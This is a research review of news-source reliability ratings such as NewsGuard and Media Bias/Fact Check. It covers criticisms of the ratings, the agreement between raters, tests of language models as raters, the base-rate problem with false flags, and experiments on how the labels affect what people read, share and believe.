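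Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues' main example is the belief that the American press is liberal. They write that reformers in the early twentieth century accused newspapers of favouring business because of their corporate structure and high running costs. Conservative activists later recast this criticism as a charge of liberal bias. Accuracy in Media, a group founded in 1969, helped make the charge a cause of the conservative movement, and Fox News later made it mainstream. MBFC now rates many mainstream outlets as left of centre, and researchers find this plausible. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues think that the ratings and the researchers' expectations both come from this conservative campaign. They say that MBFC has quantified "hegemony", meaning the common-sense ideas that a ruling class spreads to keep its position.

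Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues use the same reasoning to discount agreement between raters. If two thermometers agree, both are probably working. But if MBFC, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes Media share the same assumptions, they'll agree whether or not those assumptions are right. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues suggest that all three seek neutrality by sampling average people. This fits Ad Fontes Media's politically mixed panels, but it fits NewsGuard poorly, since its trained analysts apply written criteria.

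The argument is especially strong against automated labelling. A program can learn to read handwritten digits from labelled examples because people agree about what a seven looks like, but they disagree about what makes a news outlet biased. A program trained on MBFC's ratings therefore learns one side of a dispute.

Defenders of labels reject the first premise for reliability. Anyone can check whether a site published an invented quotation, corrected it or named its owner without defining "liberal". A rater still has to decide which stories to check and how much each failing should count, and political assumptions can affect those decisions. Even so, the argument is much stronger against ratings of bias than against ratings of factual accuracy.

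It is also unclear how far Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues want to take their criticism. They say they do not deny that outlets can be compared quantitatively, and they call MBFC's method "sloppy", which suggests that a more careful rater could do better. Yet they also write that "there can be no neutral dataset", which would apply to every rater, however careful. The criticism of MBFC alone leaves room for a better list, but accepting the broader claim would mean treating any list as one political perspective among several.

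A communication researcher interviewed for *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (Heuer, 2025) took a position between these two. The researcher warned that there is "no objective map to classify different sources", because classifying them is always political, but still favoured highlighting reliable sources.

Both Ferguson and Ruiz Iglesias's team accuse raters of presenting politics as fact. Ferguson thinks NewsGuard is too lenient with left-leaning outlets, while Ruiz Iglesias's team thinks MBFC has absorbed a conservative attack on the press. They are discussing different raters and different kinds of score, so both criticisms could be right or both could be wrong.

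### Labels as advice that must withstand attack

Heuer and Glassman (2024), in *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, and Schlichtkrull support tools that help people judge sources, but on conditions. Their combined argument is this:

1. Malicious actors will study any criteria that become widely used and will try to appear to meet them.
2. Some criteria are cheap to fake, such as a professional design or a reassuring "About us" page. Others are costly to fake, such as a good reputation with independent sources.
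3. Lessons and tools built on the cheap criteria will therefore help propagandists look reliable.
4. Every judgment about a source depends on other sources, which may also be wrong.
5. A label should therefore be evidence for a person to weigh, and should not trigger automatic penalties.

The first three premises come from Heuer and Glassman, who use signalling theory, the study of why some signals are trustworthy, to distinguish criteria that are easy to fake from those that are hard to fake. Lifting a heavy object is good evidence of strength because a weak person can't do it. Stating an age on a social media profile is poor evidence because anyone can type any number. They advise teachers and developers to leave out criteria that are easy to fake, unless they take extra precautions. They are less worried about imitation that requires real improvement. If a one-sided site starts to cover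 every side of an issue fairly to earn a better rating, it has become more reliable.

Schlichtkrull's software searches the web and writes a "media background check", a short text about an outlet's owner, funding, known biases and failed fact-checks. He warns that the pages it draws on may be unreliable, and so may any pages used to check those. A background check can establish trust only for a reader who already trusts some sources, so he suggests letting readers follow the evidence back as far as they wish. He also says that nobody should use his data or models for automated content moderation.

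Heuer and Glassman are less strict about keeping labels advisory. They call freedom of speech the most important design goal and say that none of their criteria tell people what to think. But they also suggest that platforms could use the criteria to add warnings and remove certain websites, as long as the process is transparent and explainable. Schlichtkrull wants language models, as well as people, to use background checks when they answer questions, which complicates his position. If a model plays down a source because of a background check, the user reads an answer that already reflects a judgment about that source.

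Critics of concentrated power doubt that reliability labels will remain advisory. NewsGuard, for example, offers its scores as information, but advertisers use them to decide where to place ads. A developer who publishes a dataset has even less control over its use, since users can easily ignore a request not to automate decisions with it.

NewsGuard's disclosure criteria conflict with the advice to leave out criteria that sites can easily fake, but there is a reasonable case for keeping them, because readers of an honest site benefit from knowing who owns it.

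Another dispute is over political alignment, which Heuer and Glassman count among the criteria that are hard to fake. They regard a site's decision to feature only certain political actors or ideas as "hard evidence" that it is unreliable. They also argue that raters who ignore alignment may help propagandists, and suggest that companies such as Facebook and NewsGuard leave it out to appear neutral. A tool that followed Heuer and Glassman here could mark down an accurate opinion magazine for its politics, an outcome that both Ferguson and Ruiz Iglesias's team fear.

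### The questions in dispute

The four views part on four questions:

- Are the labels valid? NewsGuard and Ruiz Iglesias's team disagree most sharply here. Agreement between raters can't settle the matter, because the critics put that agreement down to shared assumptions. A better test would compare labels with something other than another rater's opinion, such as a record of the false stories each outlet has published. Ferguson's antitrust argument doesn't depend on the answer, since he holds that an agreed boycott is illegal whatever its justification.
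- Do the labels help? The case for labels as a public aid assumes that people who see them make better judgments. One of the scholars Heuer interviewed doubted that a label could persuade anyone with a fundamental distrust of the media, and another worried that labels seem too didactic. If readers ignored labels while advertisers followed them, the public would get little of the benefit and outlets would still bear the cost.
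- How easily can people abuse them? A defence against one misuse can make another worse. Giving heavy weight to reputation, for example, makes a good label harder to fake, but it also hurts an honest new outlet that has not yet earned a reputation.
- Who should control them? NewsGuard wants private raters with published criteria and no government role in choosing the news. Ferguson accepts private raters but wants the government to police how companies use their lists. Schlichtkrull would leave the final judgment to the reader, which is possible only where the reader can see the label.

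## Whether the labels measure reliability

No definitive record exists of how reliable each outlet is, so most of the evidence on whether the labels are correct is indirect. Defenders of the labels often point out that different raters tend to agree.

### Agreement between raters

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, collected ratings of 11,520 web domains from six sources and converted them to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The sources were NewsGuard (8,178 domains), a merged collection of lists of problematic sites (4,767), MBFC (3,216), the Iffy index of unreliable sites (1,388), Ad Fontes Media (283), and eight professional fact-checkers who had scored 60 sites for an earlier experiment.

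The researchers measured how closely each pair of sources agreed. They used Pearson's correlation, which works like Spearman's but compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, and the team concluded that experts generally agree about which sites are better than others. The table gives some of the scores, with the team's own combined score in the last column. NewsGuard lets researchers publish only a handful of its ratings.

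| Outlet | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | unpublished | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

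Two sets of ratings can correlate strongly and still differ widely on individual outlets. MBFC gave the progressive site Common Dreams 0.75, while the fact-checkers gave it 0.03. When a list runs from Reuters to hoax sites, the scores of raters who can tell those extremes apart will correlate strongly, even if the raters disagree about many of the outlets in between.

Some of the agreement also comes from overlap between the sources. The Iffy index consists of sites that MBFC rated low in credibility, so its agreement with MBFC does not independently confirm the ratings. Lin and colleagues also gave every site missing from the index a perfect score of 1. As a result, the site What Does It Mean has an Iffy score of 1, although the fact-checkers gave it 0 and MBFC gave it 0.11.

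Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues argue that even raters who work separately may agree because they share assumptions, not because they are accurate. If every rater expects a named owner, a staff page and a published address, they will all mark down a site that exiled journalists run anonymously, however accurate it is. Lin and colleagues concede that a bias common to all their sources would carry over into the combined score.

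The raters' agreement on the widest gaps between outlets is more likely to come from accuracy than from shared taste. Anyone can check that a hoax site publishes hoaxes, and shared taste alone is unlikely to explain why all these raters put Reuters above such a site. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy for outlets in the middle of the scale, where raters weigh tone, disclosure and balance as well as false stories.

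The combined score needs particular care because many researchers use it. No set of ratings covered all 11,520 domains, so the team used software to predict each missing rating from the existing ones. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several measures that captures the most variation in them. The resulting score captured 68% of the variation.

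Software therefore supplied much of what later researchers treat as expert judgment. The fact-checkers rated only 60 domains, so more than 99% of the values in their column of the completed data are predictions. The team also made several versions of the completed data and kept the one in which the sets of ratings agreed most. The correlations between the original ratings are better evidence because this choice did not affect them.

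The combined score also measures more than accuracy. It includes MBFC's and Ad Fontes Media's ratings of political bias, reversed so that less partisan outlets score higher. An accurate but strongly partisan magazine would probably lose points.

An outlet's label depends on where researchers set the cutoffs. Fox News has a combined score of 0.53 and MSNBC 0.59. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) sets the cutoff at 0.5, which makes both "high-quality". *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* uses a middle category from 0.33 to 0.66, which makes both "questionable". Both are below the 0.6 threshold in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024).

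### The case against Media Bias/Fact Check

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues argue that ratings of political bias can't be neutral, and they also examined how MBFC calculates its scores. The project started as a post on The Luddite, a self-described anticapitalist tech blog, but the criticism of MBFC's calculations doesn't depend on the team's politics.

MBFC scores factual reporting from 0 to 10, with lower scores being better, but its data feed gives only a category. The categories cover unequal ranges. "Very High" requires a score of exactly 0, "High" covers 0.1 to 1.9, and "Mostly Factual" covers 2.0 to 4.4, the widest range. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues object that MBFC explains neither these widths nor the weights used to calculate the score.

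For example, an imaginary outlet with ten failed fact-checks, the maximum that MBFC counts, but perfect marks for sourcing, transparency and balance would get 10 × 0.4 = 4.0, because failed fact-checks make up 40% of the score. Another imaginary outlet has no failed fact-checks and perfect sourcing, but discloses almost nothing about itself (7 points out of 10, weighted at 25%) and mildly favours one side (3 points, weighted at 10%). It would get 7 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.05.

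Both outlets are rated "Mostly Factual", though a real outlet with ten failed fact-checks would probably lose points for sourcing too. Still, a program trained on these categories cannot distinguish a site that gets facts wrong from one that hides its owner.

The separate credibility score depends partly on factors that an outlet can't control. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) gives the *Bangkok Post* as a worked example. The paper gets 1 point for a "Mixed" factual record, 2 for only a slight political lean, 2 for high traffic and 1 for being at least ten years old. MBFC then subtracts a point because Thailand has limited press freedom, which leaves the paper with 5 points and a "Medium" credibility rating.

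Half of the points the paper earned came from its size and age. Without the deduction, it would have had 6 points and "High" credibility, despite its mixed factual record. The deduction is also a crude correction, because it applies to every outlet in a country. In the most repressive countries, an independent newspaper loses the same 2 points as the state broadcaster.

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues add that MBFC puts 12 of 13 countries with strained or hostile relations with the United States in its lowest category for freedom, "total oppression". This is weak evidence of bias because the list includes North Korea and Belarus, and because MBFC averages scores from Reporters Without Borders and Freedom House instead of judging the countries itself.

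The team's strongest finding is that researchers who use MBFC often misdescribe it. Of the 372 papers that mention MBFC, 42 contain the phrase "fact-checking organization", often as a description of it. MBFC's own website says its sole owner, Dave Van Zandt, is not a journalist. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found no paper that adequately described the ratings as one person's opinions. Lin and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that "a team of researchers and journalists" maintains the site. "One person's opinions" is a little too strong, however, since Van Zandt has help with the research.

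MBFC ratings from before and after January 2025 may not be comparable. MBFC introduced its current scoring system that month and applies it to sources as it reviews or re-reviews them. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found no archive of the earlier data, and most of the papers in their collection predate the change.

The nearest thing to a reply is MBFC's methodology page, which it updated on August 19, 2026, a month after the criticism appeared. There MBFC cites the count of 372 papers as a sign of how widely scholars use it, without mentioning that the study behind the count urges them to stop. The page also has new definitions, including one of communism. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues had complained that MBFC defined communism as full government ownership of industry, whereas communists describe a stateless society. MBFC now defines it as a classless system with common ownership. It also tells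 researchers to treat its ratings as "structured human assessments", but it has kept the uneven categories and the points for traffic, age and press freedom.

Researchers mostly choose MBFC for practical reasons. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, used it because it had the largest set of biased and unreliable outlets and covered both Germany and the United States. They warn that its American political scale may fit German outlets badly. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* reports an analysis run with both NewsGuard's and MBFC's ratings, so that no single organisation's definition would determine the result.

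Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues show that MBFC documents its judgments poorly and that scholars have used its ratings without examining them carefully. They don't show how often its factual ratings are wrong, which would have required re-rating a sample of outlets or comparing the ratings with an independent record of errors. Their examples of odd results, such as *HuffPost*'s place at the far left of the scale, concern its ratings of political bias.

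### How errors in seed labels spread

The usual tests can't reveal mistakes that software has copied from its seed labels. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 outlets and gets 100 wrong. A program that reproduces all the rater's labels will score 100% when tested against them, though only 900 are correct. A program that labels every outlet correctly will score 90%, so a developer who trusts the test will choose the worse program.

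A rater's consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones. Random mistakes may affect a program trained on the ratings less because they follow no pattern. But if a rater habitually marks down sites without a staff page, the program learns to treat a missing staff page as a sign of unreliability, and it then applies this rule to thousands of sites that the rater never saw.

To find consistent mistakes in the ratings, a developer needs evidence from outside the labels, such as new reviews by people who haven't seen the old ones. Testing on ratings hidden during training, as developers normally do, doesn't reveal these mistakes because the hidden ratings contain them too.

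Datasets that look separate often share source data. The Iffy index uses MBFC's ratings, Lin and colleagues' combined score uses both, and newer systems, including CrediBench, use that score as their benchmark. A developer who trains a program on MBFC's ratings and tests it on the combined score may therefore mistake the test for an independent check.

Descriptions of the combined score become less accurate as they are passed on. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* describes it as the work of six independent expert sources, including NewsGuard. But the sources are not all independent, because the Iffy index depends on MBFC, and Lin and colleagues left NewsGuard's ratings out of the published score to comply with the company's terms.

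Site ratings can also become labels for individual articles. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) uses a website's combined score to measure the quality of its articles, because people can't rate tens of thousands of articles by hand. Lin and colleagues point out that low-quality sites often republish stories from better sources, such as the Associated Press. Under this method, the same accurate AP story could be labeled high quality on one site and low quality on another.

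### Language models as raters

Language models might offer a second opinion, since they can rate news sources without being trained on a list of ratings. In the largest test, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, without any articles. They asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site, and compared the answers with Lin and colleagues' combined score.

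On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' ratings correlated far more strongly with one another than with the human ratings (only 0.50 on average). Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of outlets in their training data, which probably overlaps across models.

In a manual check of 200 sites, some models gave ratings to sites they had failed to identify. Others confused one organisation with another. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's site.

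Yang and Menczer also told each model to identify as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. They tested this on 2,683 sites whose political audience earlier researchers had measured by matching Twitter accounts to US voter records. They subtracted the human rating of each site from the model's rating and compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites.

The models' bias depended strongly on the political identity they were assigned. All nine favoured right-leaning sites when assigned a Republican identity, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when assigned a Democratic one. With no assigned identity, seven still favoured left-leaning sites. When assigned an Independent identity, five showed no significant bias and the other four favoured left-leaning sites.

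These results measure bias relative to the human ratings. The models' true bias would be larger than Yang and Menczer report if the human raters were too harsh on conservative sites, and smaller if they were too lenient. The effect of the assigned identity doesn't depend on the raters' accuracy, because the sites stayed the same and only the instruction changed. Anyone who can edit a model's instructions can therefore shift its ratings without changing any data about the outlets.

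The models in this test date from 2024, and later ones may do better. Wenzel Neves and colleagues tested three models on 47 well-known outlets and found much closer agreement with MBFC, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for the credibility of American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for German ones. Well-known outlets are probably easier to rate. Some of the models had apparently also learned MBFC's ratings in training, in which case their agreement isn't independent support for those ratings. Explanations from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B mentioned MBFC 88 times, and those from Meta's Llama 3.3 mentioned it three times.

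### The partisan gap

The Media Research Center, a conservative press monitor, has repeatedly calculated NewsGuard's average scores for left- and right-leaning outlets. It sorts the outlets using a chart from AllSides, which rates media by political leaning. *NewsGuard Ratings System Heavily Skews in Favor of Left-Wing Outlets* (Vazquez, 2021) reported averages of 93 for outlets on the left and 66 for those on the right. *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023) found a 25-point gap. The averages were 91 and 66, according to the Washington Examiner's *Media 'watchdog' grades with heavy left-wing bias*.

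The Center found a similar pattern at Ad Fontes Media. According to The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying To Influence What News Sites You Visit*, the company rated 64% of the left-leaning outlets in the Center's analysis as reliable, but only 32% of the right-leaning ones.

The gap is real, and it also appears in ratings other than NewsGuard's. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* reports a correlation of −0.35 between how far right a site's audience leans and the site's combined quality score, which excludes NewsGuard's ratings. The cause of the gap is disputed. Raters may judge conservative outlets more harshly for the same conduct, or conservative outlets may break the raters' rules more often. An average doesn't show which explanation is right. It also depends on which outlets AllSides lists, and it gives a small opinion site the same weight as a national newspaper.

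Ad Fontes Media's reply, *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased*, points out that the company has critics on both sides. This is weak evidence of fairness, since a rater can annoy both sides and still treat one worse.

A study from the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, gives NewsGuard a stronger defence. The institute's announcement, *NewsGuard: Study Finds No Bias Against Conservative News Outlets* (2025), says that bias against conservative sources seems unlikely in either NewsGuard's selection or its scoring. The researchers attribute the gap to a large number of right-wing American sites with poor professional standards. They also found an average score of 57 in the United States, compared with 77 in Germany and Austria.

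The researchers argue, among other things, that NewsGuard's ratings agree with those of other fact-checking projects. This won't persuade a critic who thinks that all these projects lean the same way. Jana Lasser co-wrote both the study and the comparison of six rating sources, and helped to compile one of the six.

Better evidence comes from people whom conservatives have less reason to distrust. As Yang and Menczer recount, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked ordinary Americans to rate news sources in 2019. Participants' ratings reflected their own politics, but the combined ratings from both sides correlated strongly with the judgments of professional fact-checkers. If the fact-checkers' judgments were mainly a product of left-wing opinion, they should have differed more from ratings that gave conservatives' views full weight.

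*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) applies a similar idea to Community Notes, a system in which users of X flag misleading posts and a flag counts only if people with diverse views agree on it. Users had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the site. The study covers posts, not outlets, so it supports the labels only indirectly. But it suggests that a fair rater shouldn't expect identical results for both sides.

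This reply has two limits. A politically mixed panel may still favour outlets that its members have heard of, and Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues would object that ordinary people on both sides have absorbed the same conventional ideas about the press. The evidence is also little help in judging the size of the gap. Conservative outlets may really break the rules more often, and NewsGuard may still mark them down too far. A fairer test would give raters articles without the outlet's name and compare left-wing and right-wing outlets with similar records of error.

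Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared MBFC's ratings of 27 American outlets with a survey of public trust in them. The correlation was 0.72 for Democrats and 0.77 for Independents. For Republicans it was −0.47, which was not statistically significant in such a small sample. Trust is a poor measure of accuracy, but these figures suggest that many Republicans would reject the labels.

Even if a gap in average reliability between left-wing and right-wing outlets is accurate, automated labels can treat particular outlets unfairly. If most of the unreliable sites in the training data are right-wing, a program may treat right-wing vocabulary or links as signs of unreliability. It would then tend to mark down a careful conservative newspaper for sharing those features. The program's overall accuracy could remain high, so a developer would notice the problem only by calculating how often it wrongly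 flags outlets on each side.

### False flags and base rates

A tool that flags only a small share of reliable outlets can still be wrong about most of the outlets it flags. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 outlets are unreliable, and a tool flags 80% of the unreliable outlets and 5% of the reliable ones. It would flag 400 unreliable outlets and 475 reliable ones.

| | Unreliable outlets | Reliable outlets | Total |
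|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 875 outlets, and 475 of them, or 54%, are legitimate. This happens because there are 19 reliable outlets for every unreliable one, so a small percentage of the reliable group outnumbers a large percentage of the unreliable group. In general, if *p* is the share of outlets that are unreliable, *c* the share of those that the tool catches and *f* the false flag rate, then:

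share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]

How often a flag is wrong depends heavily on the base rate, the share of outlets that are unreliable. If 25% of the outlets were unreliable, the same tool would catch 2,000 of them and wrongly flag 375 others, so only 16% of its flags would be wrong. Developers often test their tools on collections with many unreliable sites, which makes a flag look more trustworthy than it would be on the open web.

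Nobody knows the true base rate of unreliable sites, partly because estimates depend on the rater. Lin and colleagues found scores below 0.6 for 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated, compared with 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media rated. The fact-checkers' list deliberately included many fake and highly partisan sites, so neither figure describes news sites in general.

A flag from the tool in the example still raises the chance that an outlet is unreliable from 5% to 46%, which is a good reason for a person to take a closer look. At the pace of NewsGuard's analysts, one person could review all 875 flagged outlets in about 15 months, while all 10,000 would take more than 14 years. But an advertiser who blocked every flagged outlet would cut off more reliable outlets than unreliable ones. To bring wrong flags down to a tenth of all flags while still catching 400 unreliable outlets,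 the developer would have to reduce the false flag rate from 5% to just under 0.5%.

### Which outlets the tools are likeliest to misjudge

Wrong flags are unlikely to be spread evenly across outlets. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,500 reliable outlets in the example are small or new, and the tool wrongly flags 15% of these but only 2.3% of the rest. The overall false flag rate is still 5%, but about 300 of the 475 wrong flags are on about a fifth of the reliable outlets. The percentages are invented, but there is some evidence for the pattern.

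Small outlets often have no human rating for software to learn from. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, the combined score covers 71.5% of the news domains that AI search tools cited, and these domains received 80.8% of the citations, so the unrated domains were cited less often on average. The researchers labelled these unrated domains "unknown quality", which is safer than treating a missing rating as good or bad.

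Language models also have less information about small outlets. All nine models in Yang and Menczer's test were less likely to rate unpopular sites than popular ones. The accuracy of the ratings they did give had no clear connection with a site's popularity. Mujahid and colleagues, however, found lower accuracy for sites with less traffic. The results may differ because Yang and Menczer instructed the models to indicate when they had no information about a site, which would have removed many of the worst guesses.

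The main risk to new outlets comes from tools that rely on links or on what a language model learned in training. Eldifrawi and colleagues' results suggest that software can avoid much of this risk by analyzing enough of a site's articles.

Coverage is much worse outside English. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) compares news results in Brazil, Britain and the United States. The combined score was available for 40.9% of the British and American outlets but missing for most of the Brazilian ones, so the researchers had to leave Brazil out of their analysis of quality. A program trained on this score would have little data on what a reliable Brazilian newspaper looks like.

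There is less evidence that tools misjudge non-English outlets than that they lack labels for them. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B gave a usable answer to 93.6% of English prompts and 89.0% of German ones, and that its factual ratings were slightly less accurate in German. Yet all three of their models agreed with MBFC more closely on German outlets than on American ones. The 20 German outlets were prominent enough to appear in a national survey, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would rate a local paper in a language with less text online.

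## Whether labels help readers and decision-makers

An accurate label helps readers only if they notice it, believe it and act on it. Researchers have tested this by measuring which sites people visit, what they share and what they believe. In survey experiments, labels have changed what people say they would share and, less consistently, what they believe. In ordinary browsing, the average effect has been close to zero.

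### A trial in people's own browsers

Aslett, Guess and colleagues ran the most realistic test, reported in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022). In May and June 2020 they surveyed American adults and gave a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which then marked links with green or red shields instead of scores. Both surveys were completed by 3,337 people, and 968 people also let the researchers record the websites they visited.

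About 95% of the chosen group installed the extension as the researchers asked, and 80% also passed a second check near the end of the trial.

After three to four weeks, the researchers found no detectable change in the news people read. They used five measures, including the average NewsGuard score of the sites visited and the number of visits to unreliable sites. Every estimated effect was below 0.08 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another, and researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small.)

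Beliefs didn't change either. Participants judged ten widely shared statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false. The effects on belief in both the false and the true statements were below 0.03 standard deviations. Trust in the media also stayed the same.

One likely reason is that most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the trial, and the average score of the news they read was 87.6 out of 100. They also had few chances to compare labels in a list of links, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. The researchers could not see which labels appeared on people's screens, so they could not tell how many participants ignored the labels and how many rarely saw one.

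The tenth of participants who read the least reliable news may have benefited. The average score of the news they read rose by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in the two weeks after July 1, when NewsGuard began to charge for the extension and the free shields stopped showing ratings. For someone whose news averaged 65 points, a 5.4% rise would be about 3.5 points. Aslett and colleagues suggest that the effect grew because people had learned which sites to avoid.

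This result is promising but weak. It rests on about 97 people, a tenth of the 968 participants, split between those who were offered the extension and those who were not. The researchers also chose this analysis after finding no average effect. They found no significant improvement in the news read by older people, Republicans or people with poor digital skills, all groups that were more likely to read unreliable news. A trial that recruited only heavy readers of unreliable sites would give a much clearer answer.

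Users' approval is poor evidence of a benefit. In the second survey, 41% of those who had installed the extension said they liked it, although it had not measurably changed what the group as a whole read or believed.

### Choosing which pages to follow

Labels may work better when people see them while choosing their sources. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) tested this in a five-week Facebook experiment with more than 3,000 recruits. Some participants used a page where they could follow or unfollow news outlets with one click. Others used the same page with added reliability information based on NewsGuard's ratings. A smaller group received only the information.

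Combining the information with the page raised the average reliability of the outlets people followed by 0.22 standard deviations, about the same as the gap between participants with and without a college degree. Neither had a detectable effect by itself, although the group that received only the information was small enough that the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

The researchers' surveys suggest that participants lacked accurate information about the reliability of their news and rarely reviewed which pages they followed. Participants knew roughly how partisan their news was, with a correlation of 0.61 between their estimates and the actual figures, but for reliability the correlation was only 0.19. Most said they followed pages because someone had shared a story or Facebook had suggested the page, not because they had looked for it.

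The change in the pages people followed lasted beyond the final survey, four weeks later, and affected what they read. Among participants who let the researchers track their browsing, following an outlet through the experiment raised the chance of visiting its site in the next month by about 11 percentage points. However, people mostly chose from the outlets the researchers offered, so whoever designs such a page has considerable influence over the result.

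Urging people to follow better sources appears to achieve less. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (Kurek, Budak and colleagues, 2025) tested advertisements in an experiment covering 28,582 X users who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. A persuasive message about a well-known health institution drew the most clicks, but the advertisements did not change whom people followed. The advertisements were not reliability labels, but the result is a reason not to count clicks as a change in habits.

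### Sharing

The evidence that labels affect sharing is stronger, though it comes from what people say they would do. Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023), in *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, showed 24 headlines, half true and half false, to 1,627 Americans who had passed attention checks. One group saw no ratings. In the other two groups, half the headlines carried a rating of their source from one to five stars. Eight professional fact-checkers supplied the ratings for one of these groups, and 970 ordinary people supplied them for the other.

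The table shows differences in willingness to share relative to the group with no ratings, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Headlines | Fact-checkers' ratings | Ordinary people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| False, with stars | −8.4 | −4.2 |
| False, without stars | −6.4 | −3.5 |
| True, with stars | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| True, without stars | −1.9 | −0.2 |

All four reductions for false headlines were statistically significant, and none of the changes for true headlines were. The ratings therefore discouraged people from sharing false stories without making them noticeably less willing to share true ones.

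This experiment favoured the labels. The false headlines came from seven sites known for fabricating or grossly distorting news, and the true ones came from sources that fact-checkers rated highly. Outside the experiment, readers also see many outlets in the middle of the scale, where a star rating is less informative and raters disagree more. The participants were also answering questions about headlines, so they had more reason to look at the stars than someone scrolling through a feed.

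Sharing may still be easier to change than reading. Aslett and colleagues point out that people risk looking foolish if they share a false story, but can read one without anyone knowing.

### Belief

Experiments on belief often test labels other than source-reliability labels. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2025) tested warnings on individual pieces of information. The 2,049 participants saw warnings attributed to a platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI system. All four reduced trust in false information, and all but those from other users reduced willingness to share it. The AI warnings worked best among people with little trust in news organisations, while people with high trust responded about equally to all four.

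Automated labels could have an advantage among the people who most distrust journalists, since many of them would also distrust a journalist's rating. But this advantage depends on what readers think produced the label. A program trained on human ratings would gain the trust of readers who might reject those same ratings if they knew their source.

*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports a similar pattern. In the study, 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines and how likely they would be to share them. Some saw political bias labels from Ground News, a news aggregator, and others saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline.

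On average, Ground News labels and ChatGPT's verdicts both made headlines seem more accurate, and the Ground News labels had a slightly larger effect. But people discounted the Ground News labels when a headline conflicted with their politics, and conservatives found these labels less persuasive. ChatGPT's verdicts influenced people of all political views, raising belief in headlines labeled accurate and lowering belief in those labeled inaccurate. The verdicts also made people more willing to share headlines overall. The Ground News labels had smaller effects on sharing and made conservatives less willing to share.

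Hoq and colleagues measured how far people followed the labels, not whether their judgments improved. A persuasive label does harm when it is wrong. According to *Belief in False Information* (2026), a review of earlier research, warning labels generally reduce belief in false information but can also lead people to blindly trust a mistaken flag.

### Whether unlabelled sites seem endorsed

If only some false stories carry a warning, readers may assume that somebody has checked the others and found them true. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate and made people more willing to share them. If the effect also applied to whole outlets, a new propaganda site would gain credibility because nobody had rated it yet.

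Celadin and colleagues found that people who saw star ratings on some headlines also became less willing to share false headlines without ratings, probably because the ratings reminded them to think about sources. The researchers had designed the experiment to test for this effect but forgot to include it in their published plan, so the result needs repeating.

The design of the labels may explain part of the difference. Both good and bad sources received stars, so a missing rating did not suggest that a source had been checked and found reliable. A browser extension that warns only about known bad sites gives readers more reason to assume that a site without a warning is reliable. Such a tool should indicate when it has no information about a site.

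Honest outlets without ratings might also lose readers. In the experiment, willingness to share true headlines without ratings fell by 1.9 points when other headlines carried star ratings from fact-checkers. The drop was not statistically significant, but the results are compatible with a loss of up to about 5 points.

### Whether warnings lower trust in good sources

Many media literacy lessons teach students to doubt what they read and investigate it for themselves. In a 2018 talk, *You Think You Want Media Literacy… Do You?*, the technology scholar danah boyd argued that this can lead them to distrust professional journalism and rely on their own instincts, or on search results that manipulators have prepared for them. One of her examples was the Russian state broadcaster RT, which used the slogan "Question More".

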